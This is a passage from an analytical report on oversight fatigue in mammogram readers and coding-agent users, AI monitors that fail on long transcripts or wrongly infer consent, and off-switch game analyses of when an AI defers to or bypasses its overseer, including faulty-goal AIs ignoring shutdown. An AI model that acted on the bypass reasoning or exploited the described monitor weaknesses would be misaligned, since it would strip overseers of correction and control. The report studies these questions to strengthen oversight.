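Many readers went straight from one batch to the next. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) used the trial's time stamps to join these batches into longer sessions. A session ended when the reader made no decision for 20 minutes. They also added interval cancers from the next three years.

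Across 200 consecutive women, the recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds. Sensitivity did not change significantly, though a modest decline is possible. The odds of finding a cancer changed by an estimated factor of 0.998 for every five additional women, which compounds to about 8% lower odds after 200 women (uncertainty range: 21% lower to 3% higher).

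A Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which the 2024 paper discusses, did find a small decline in detection. Over the first 100 women, radiologists' detection rate fell by 0.2 cancers per 1,000 (5%), and their false alarms fell by 10 per 1,000 (19%). The study did not include interval cancers, and the radiologists may have set difficult cases aside for later. The English researchers could check for a similar problem because the readers worked in opposite directions in half of the batches. Recalls fell whichever direction the readers worked in.

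In both countries, readers seem to have become less willing to flag a woman, rather than less able to tell cancer from normal tissue. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that English readers start with such a low threshold for recall that the women they stop recalling have only minimal signs of cancer. A break partly resets the threshold, and a longer one resets it further.

### When problems are rare

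An overseer may also miss more problems because nearly every case is harmless. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of targets when targets appeared half the time, 16% when they appeared 10% of the time, and 30% when they appeared 1% of the time.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect among 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the hospital's ordinary screening work, slowly enough that only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found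 the same seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the hospital's screening.

The setting changed along with the share of cases that were cancer, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. They could not test a high cancer rate in the clinic, because radiologists would notice if half of their patients had cancer.

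*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to distinguish targets from other items did not change significantly. Professionals showed no clear advantage over novices. The shift was larger in experiments where people learned after every image whether they were right. The true effect may be smaller than the average, since smaller studies reported larger shifts and more than half of the eligible results lacked usable data. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, perhaps because the task was easy.

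Radiologists rarely find out right away whether they were correct, so laboratory experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate how much the problem affects them. Someone approving an agent's commands may get feedback closer to that in the experiments, because each approved command that works seems to confirm that approving it was right.

If rarity raises the miss rate, sending fewer cases to an overseer can help even if the overseer never tires. Suppose 10 of 1,000 actions are harmful, and Wolfe's laboratory figures apply. An overseer who sees all 1,000 will miss 30% of the harmful ones, or three. If a filter sends the overseer only 100 actions, including nine of the harmful ones, the overseer will miss about 16% of those nine. Adding the one harmful action that the filter didn't send brings the total missed to about 2.4. But if the filter sends only eight of the harmful actions, the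 total rises to about 3.3, which is worse than sending everything.

### A model in which more oversight lets more danger through

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a human whose reliability falls as requests accumulate. The model uses 125 actions a coding agent might take, many chosen to be difficult. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block.

Three simulated reviewers, all language models, labelled the same actions. They were told to act as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strictly rule-following person. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.52. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. The three reviewers' instructions called for different attitudes to risk, so this kappa cannot be used to estimate how often real people would disagree.

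In the main simulation, an automatic guard gives each action a risk score and escalates those at or above a threshold. The chance that the human stops a dangerous action is:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − C))

C is the human's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before their reliability starts to fall. If C is 25, reliability is 100% up to 25 reviews, 90% at 30, and 20% from 65 onwards.

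| Capacity (reviews) | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A guard's best escalation rate is somewhere in the middle, because escalating too rarely lets dangerous actions through unreviewed and escalating too often tires the human.

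This result depends on the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than measured. If the reviewer caught the same share of dangerous actions however many requests arrived, escalating everything would let the fewest through. Turan also left out recovery after a break and assumed that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake. Turan calls the result a reason to study real reviewers.

The best rates of 64% and 72% would not apply to ordinary work either, because 83 of the 125 actions (66%) were dangerous by Turan's labels. Where nearly all actions are harmless, a good guard could escalate a much smaller share of them.

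*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) compares several approval policies under another assumed form of fatigue, in which each prompt makes the overseer more likely to approve the next one. The policies' ranking changed with the assumed strength of the fatigue. Using fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones covered the actions that mattered.

### How often do users of coding agents say yes?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Mammogram readers likewise clear about 95% of women. Claude Code's classifier, which cannot get tired, let through more than 99% of the harmless actions in a sample of work by Anthropic's staff.

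Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do scrutinise some requests. But people can reject a safe plan because they dislike it.

The experiment with planted dangerous commands gives more direct evidence of fatigue. Testers blocked about 17% of them early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic does not say whether it randomly assigned how many prompts each tester saw before a planted command. If not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

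Fatigue can explain only a small part of the testers' failures. They missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so without any decline they would have caught about 17% overall instead of 13.6%. Turan assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, which is far from how these testers behaved.

Many users stop answering prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users give the agent more freedom.

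*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports about agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains. These reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so we cannot use them to estimate how often prompts prevent harm.

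Refusing a request may also seem pointless. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee denied several requests and then watched the agent try another approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent still respected the intended limit.

### What developers changed

Developers first made agents ask for approval less often. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Codex, GitHub Copilot's agent mode and the sandboxed version of Claude Code ask for approval only when an action would leave the sandbox.

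Developers then replaced the human with an automated system for many of the remaining questions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) introduced Codex's automatic reviewer, and Anthropic introduced a classifier in Claude Code for the same purpose.

In early tests, the classifier's fast first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A second stage then checked the flagged actions more carefully, which cut the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. Mammogram arbiters similarly dismiss many false alarms but also some cancers.

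The 17% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 52 real dangerous actions. Anthropic concedes that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

### Do agents push people out of the loop?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the harm outlasts a tiring session, because people who approve an agent's work do less of that work themselves. They gradually lose the skills to recognise a mistake, and they lose track of what the agent is doing. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

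They also warn of a feedback loop, in which developers train agents on the approvals of tired overseers and the agents learn to write summaries that are even easier to approve.

This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older forms of automation or from people using AI for other work, such as writing essays. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions the user must authorise, often as part of a long plan. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust.

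Mammography is a partial counterexample, because a second reader does the same job as a first reader and so keeps practising the necessary skill. Someone who approves an agent's commands may no longer write any, which fits the paper's recommendation that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. The paper's other recommendations are enforced breaks, reviewing related actions together, and recording a judgement before seeing the agent's.

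Another proposal is to plant known errors and see whether the overseer catches them. This could show that an overseer has stopped paying attention, but it may not make the overseer more alert. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra images with known targets did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

### Why mammogram readers and agent users may differ

| | English mammogram readers | Users of coding agents |
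|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Accredited, with at least 5,000 cases a year | No required training in oversight |
| Timing | Sessions and breaks they largely choose | Whenever the agent asks, often during other work |
| Evidence | The images themselves | Sometimes a command whose effect is unclear |
| Checks on their decisions | A second reader, arbitration and audits | Often none |

Any of these differences could protect the readers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues consider control over pace especially important, because observers in classic vigilance experiments could not choose when the brief signals appeared. They cite a study of 22 airport baggage screeners in which performance declined over time when images arrived quickly, but showed little sign of decline at slower rates.

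The two groups also started from different thresholds, though both flagged less as they went on. The readers were recalling several women without cancer for each one with it, so most of the recalls they dropped as they became less cautious could have been false alarms. The testers were already approving most dangerous commands, so becoming less cautious meant missing more of them. This explanation is tentative because the reported results don't include how often testers blocked harmless commands.

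The CO-OPS results therefore give good reason not to assume that every overseer follows Turan's curve, but they are only weak evidence that agent users can handle unlimited requests. A better test would randomly assign users to see few or many prompts during their own work, then plant a harmless imitation of a dangerous command. It would also need to count the safe commands users refused.

### What overloads an AI overseer?

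An AI overseer that judges each request in a fresh session does not tire, get bored or lose skill between requests. A long run of harmless cases should not change its threshold unless its input includes those cases or its developer retrains it on them. It can still be slow or unavailable when too many requests arrive at once.

*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) found that language models did worse as their input grew, even on deliberately simple tasks. An AI overseer that reads an agent's whole history may therefore become less reliable as the task continues, though not from fatigue.

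Models differ in how well they handle long transcripts. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven AI monitors on agent transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. When a transcript lacked the evidence needed to spot the problem, the monitors did no better than chance at any length. With that evidence supplied, two monitors that were nearly perfect on short transcripts did barely better than chance on long ones. Their scores on short transcripts did not predict this drop, and the average across all seven monitors did not show it. A developer therefore needs to test an overseer on transcripts as long as those it will see in use.

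Earlier approvals in the input can also mislead an AI overseer. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its classifier had allowed and found that the classifier had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Sometimes the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session.

Shortening the input can help, but it can also remove evidence that the overseer needs. Anthropic's classifier performed worse on dangerous actions when it was also given the agent's messages and command output. A version given only the agent's actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

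## Should an AI defer to an overseer it expects to be wrong?

If the only aim is a correct answer, an AI should not defer to an overseer that is more likely than the AI to be wrong. But if the overseer is also there to catch an AI with faulty goals or judgement, the AI's low opinion of the overseer is a poor reason to let the AI proceed. Developers can require an AI to accept every order to stop while letting it refuse other orders that are dangerous, which works well as long as stopping is safe.

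### Accuracy and control

The threshold rule for escalation and the count of rescues and wrongful overrides both assume that the first decision-maker is trying to reach the right answer. An AI with the wrong goal may be very good at achieving that goal, and under the threshold rule it would then never escalate a decision.

Researchers call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an AI that is not corrigible to an employee who ignores criticism. The employer can normally dismiss this employee, but not if the employee blocks the dismissal with legal technicalities or manipulation. Employers need the power to dismiss even employees who usually know the job better than their managers.

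### The off-switch game

Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for conditions under which an AI would have a reason to leave its off switch working. In their game, the AI moves first and has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the human;
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the AI off;
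- switch itself off, which is worth 0.

The AI's goal is to do what is best for the human, but only the human knows what the action is worth. Suppose it is worth either +10 or −10, and the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that it is good. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the AI waits and leaves its off switch alone, a human who never errs will press the switch exactly when the action is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

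If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 6 − 10e. The table also covers cases where the AI is more confident.

| | AI 60% sure | AI 90% sure | AI 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2.0 | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| Wait, human never errs | 6.0 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Wait, human errs 5% of the time | 5.5 | 8.5 | 9.4 |
| Wait, human errs 25% of the time | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
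| Waiting is better if the human errs less than | 40% | 10% | 1% |

In this example, the AI should wait only if the human's error rate is lower than its own chance of being wrong. This is the accuracy rule, assuming that asking has no downside.

The size of the possible harm also matters. Suppose a bad action would do 50 units of harm instead of 10, and the AI is 90% sure its action is good. Acting then has an expected value of 4, while waiting for the human has an expected value of 5.5, even if the human errs a quarter of the time.

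Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic human, who makes most mistakes when little is at stake. For an action worth U, this human's chance of allowing it is:

chance of approval = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, and a higher β means a less reliable human. With a β of 5, the human wrongly stops an action worth 10 about 12% of the time and an action worth 1 about 45% of the time. If the AI's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is:

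gain = σ² × (average responsiveness of the human) − |μ| × (chance that the human overrules the AI's best guess)

Responsiveness is how quickly the chance of approval rises as the action becomes more valuable. The first term grows with the AI's uncertainty. The second is the AI's expected loss if the switch went off at random. If the AI is certain of the action's value, the first term is zero, so the AI has no reason to wait for a human who might err. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in another version of the game, where an AI facing an imperfect human will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

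Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deference is sometimes wrong. They say, for example, that a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. They also warn developers against making an AI more uncertain than the evidence justifies, because it would defer more readily but achieve less. This loss grows with the number of actions the AI can choose from.

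The game also leaves out other ways of learning what the human wants. An AI with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

### Obedience limits the AI to the human's own judgement

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a human who gives a robot a series of orders. A blindly obedient robot carries out every order, including the mistaken ones, so it can never do better than the human's own decisions. A robot could instead treat the orders as evidence of what the human wants and then choose the best action itself.

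They proved that this second robot does at least as well as the obedient one on average if its model of the human is correct, and that the two behave identically only if the human never errs. As the robot learns, it eventually follows only the orders that are best for the human. Less rational people have more to gain from such a robot in the long run, but their orders are noisier evidence, so the robot takes longer to learn from them.

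The result can reverse if the robot's model omits something the human cares about. Suppose a traveller cares about price, speed and carbon emissions, but the robot's model includes only price and speed. The traveller orders a train ticket when a flight would be cheaper and faster. Preferences about price and speed alone can't explain this order, so the robot treats it as a mistake and books the flight.

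In simulations, robots whose models left out features that people care about obeyed less than they should have and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models included irrelevant features erred towards obedience and still did better than the blindly obedient one. A developer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

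Milli and colleagues also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeys its first ten orders while checking whether its model can explain them, and keeps obeying if it can't. This robot did better than one that relied on its model from the start when the model was missing features, and equally well when nothing was missing. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now developers should make sure robots err on the side of obedience.

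### When the fault is in the AI's goal

The mathematical case for deference in the off-switch game depends on the AI reasoning correctly about what the human might want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that when a programming error makes that reasoning wrong, the AI can lose its incentive to follow shutdown commands.

In Carey's example, an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, the programmers have made a sign error, so the AI values the risky action at 2 or 54. It then takes the risky action whatever the human orders.

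This faulty AI gets the −50 outcome in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative however good the human's orders are. An off switch doesn't help if the AI decides whether to obey it, because the faulty AI is sure it is about to do something valuable.

| Version of the off switch | Best expected value for the human |
|---|---|
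| AI decides whether to obey | Negative |
| AI hard-coded to obey | At least 0.9 |
| AI hard-coded to obey, but can avoid the switch | Negative |
| AI gets a large reward for shutting down | 0, because it always shuts down |
| AI loses no reward by shutting down, and avoiding the switch costs it a little | Positive |
| AI loses no reward by shutting down, and avoiding the switch gains it a little | Negative |

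The figure of 0.9 comes from a strategy in which the human orders the safe action, then orders a shutdown if the AI takes the risky one anyway. A working AI earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, so the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

Carey also describes an AI that would pass the safeguard Milli and colleagues proposed. This AI cannot tell a better action from a worse one and records both as the same action. When the human repeatedly orders that action, the AI concludes that it understands the human perfectly, and then carries out the worse version every time. If the better action was shutting down, the AI will permanently ignore shutdown orders.

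Carey's numbers are invented, so they show that such failures are possible but not how common they are. Still, an off switch is meant for cases where other precautions have failed, so it shouldn't depend on the AI having the right goals and beliefs. Carey recommends a small, simple module that programmers can verify separately and that the AI has no incentive to remove.

A developer can calculate whether to let an AI overrule an order to stop. Suppose 1% of AI systems are faulty, and that sound systems object to 5% of orders to stop while faulty ones object to 50%. Faulty systems then make about 9% of all objections, so an objection is some evidence of a fault. If overruling the human gains 10 when the AI is sound and loses 1,000 when it is faulty, letting the AI act on its objections loses an average of about 83 per objection. If a faulty AI could lose only 10, letting it act would gain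 about 8. The case for accepting a stop that seems mistaken is therefore strongest where a faulty AI could do great damage.

### When the AI knows something the human does not

A human can reason perfectly and still give the wrong answer for lack of information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the off-switch game to an AI and a human who have different information. In its main example, an AI has some code for deleting files. The human knows which of two versions of the operating system the computer has, and the AI knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

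| Value of running the code | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer has the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human should say no on the old system, where running unknown code is worth −1 on average, and yes on the new one, where it is worth 2. This policy has an expected value of 1. The AI does better if it runs code written for the old system without asking and asks only about code written for the new one, which gives (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The best policy therefore sometimes has the AI act without asking, even though both want the same outcome and the human reasons correctly.

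Giving the human more information can make the AI ask less. In another version, the human at first sees only whether the system's version number begins with 1 or 2, and the AI should always ask. Once the human can see the full number, the best policy is for the AI to run one type of code without asking and ask only about the other, because the human now gives better answers about that other type. This raises the expected value from 1 to 1.33.

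Letting the AI explain itself can remove the problem. If it told the human which code it had, the human could approve only the two combinations that work, for an expected value of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the AI can pass on everything it has seen, it can always defer without loss. Partial communication is less reliable. In one constructed case, allowing the AI one more message changes its best policy from always asking to almost never asking.

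These results assume that asking carries no penalty and that the game has only one round. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. They also note that the value the AI maximises may not include everything the human cares about, so bypassing the human could be harmful even when it maximises that value.

An AI that expects its overseer to be wrong can often share evidence the overseer lacks, or ask whether the overseer is sure, before choosing to obey or bypass them. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes a robot that has a reason to ask for confirmation because its model of people allows for mistakes.

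### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each published rules for how their models should treat human control. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models puts being broadly safe first, which includes ensuring that humans can oversee AI during the current phase of its development.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that models should follow a chain of command that covers the Model Spec itself and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the one with higher authority. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be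 settling moral questions for everyone.

The Spec does not require blind obedience. Its hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, mostly prohibit actions such as helping to make a bomb or undermining the chain of command. The Spec also says models should favour reversible actions but should balance this against finishing the task quickly and well.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct in September 2026. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the draft bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) says the 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027.

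Anthropic's provision puts oversight first, OpenAI's sets out whose instruction prevails, and Microsoft's ban on hidden reasoning could help an overseer judge whether the model's objection is sound. None of them makes human control depend on the model's estimate of how often the human is right. That fits Carey's argument, since a faulty model would also make faulty estimates.

But a written rule works only if the model learns to follow it in training. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, partly because a model can learn to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Controls outside the model, such as the classifier in Claude Code or the reviewer in Codex, can block an action without relying on the agent to follow the rule. They are closer to Carey's hard-coded switch, although each relies on a fallible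 model to decide what to block.

### Overseers who can only veto

A developer can give an overseer the power to stop any action but not the power to make the AI take one it considers dangerous. An action then goes ahead only if both the AI and the overseer accept it.

| Disagreement | What happens | If the overseer is right | If the AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer objects, AI would act | No action | Prevents harm | Loses a useful action |
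| Overseer orders it, AI considers it dangerous | No action | Loses a useful action | Prevents harm |

This arrangement limits the damage either side can do alone. A careless or deceived overseer, or an impostor, can stop the AI's work but cannot make the AI do something harmful unless the AI also fails to recognise the danger. A faulty AI cannot act over the overseer's objection, as long as it cannot bypass the veto.

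If Waymo's remote staff had only been able to add caution, their wrong answer in the Austin school bus incident could not have released the stopped car. But they also could not have released a car that had stopped for a harmless reason and was blocking traffic.

Vetoes are worthwhile only if stopping does much less damage than the actions they prevent. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 harmless actions and 10 harmful ones, and the overseer stops 50 of the harmless ones and 9 of the harmful ones. The overseer makes 59 stops to prevent 9 harms, so the vetoes are worthwhile only if a harmful action does at least 6.6 times as much damage as a stop. If interrupting a half-finished database transfer corrupts the data, or stopping a car leaves it in a fast lane, the vetoes could do more harm than good.

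In Carey's example, shutdown does no harm. If shutting down the faulty AI did harm of size c, the human's simple strategy would be worth 0.9 − 0.1c, which is negative once c exceeds 9. Developers can reduce this harm by planning how to stop safely. A driverless car can pull off the road instead of braking where it is, and a program can finish or undo a transfer before it halts. But the AI then keeps some control after the order to stop, which a faulty AI could misuse.

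Doing nothing is sometimes the dangerous choice. The London arbiters who overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer in effect vetoed their recalls. A veto designed to prevent missed cancers would instead let arbiters recall more women but not dismiss a flag, which would cause many more false alarms. Wrongly stopping an AI that is defending a computer network during an attack could let the attacker in. When neither acting nor stopping is reliably safe, a veto prevents some errors but allows others.
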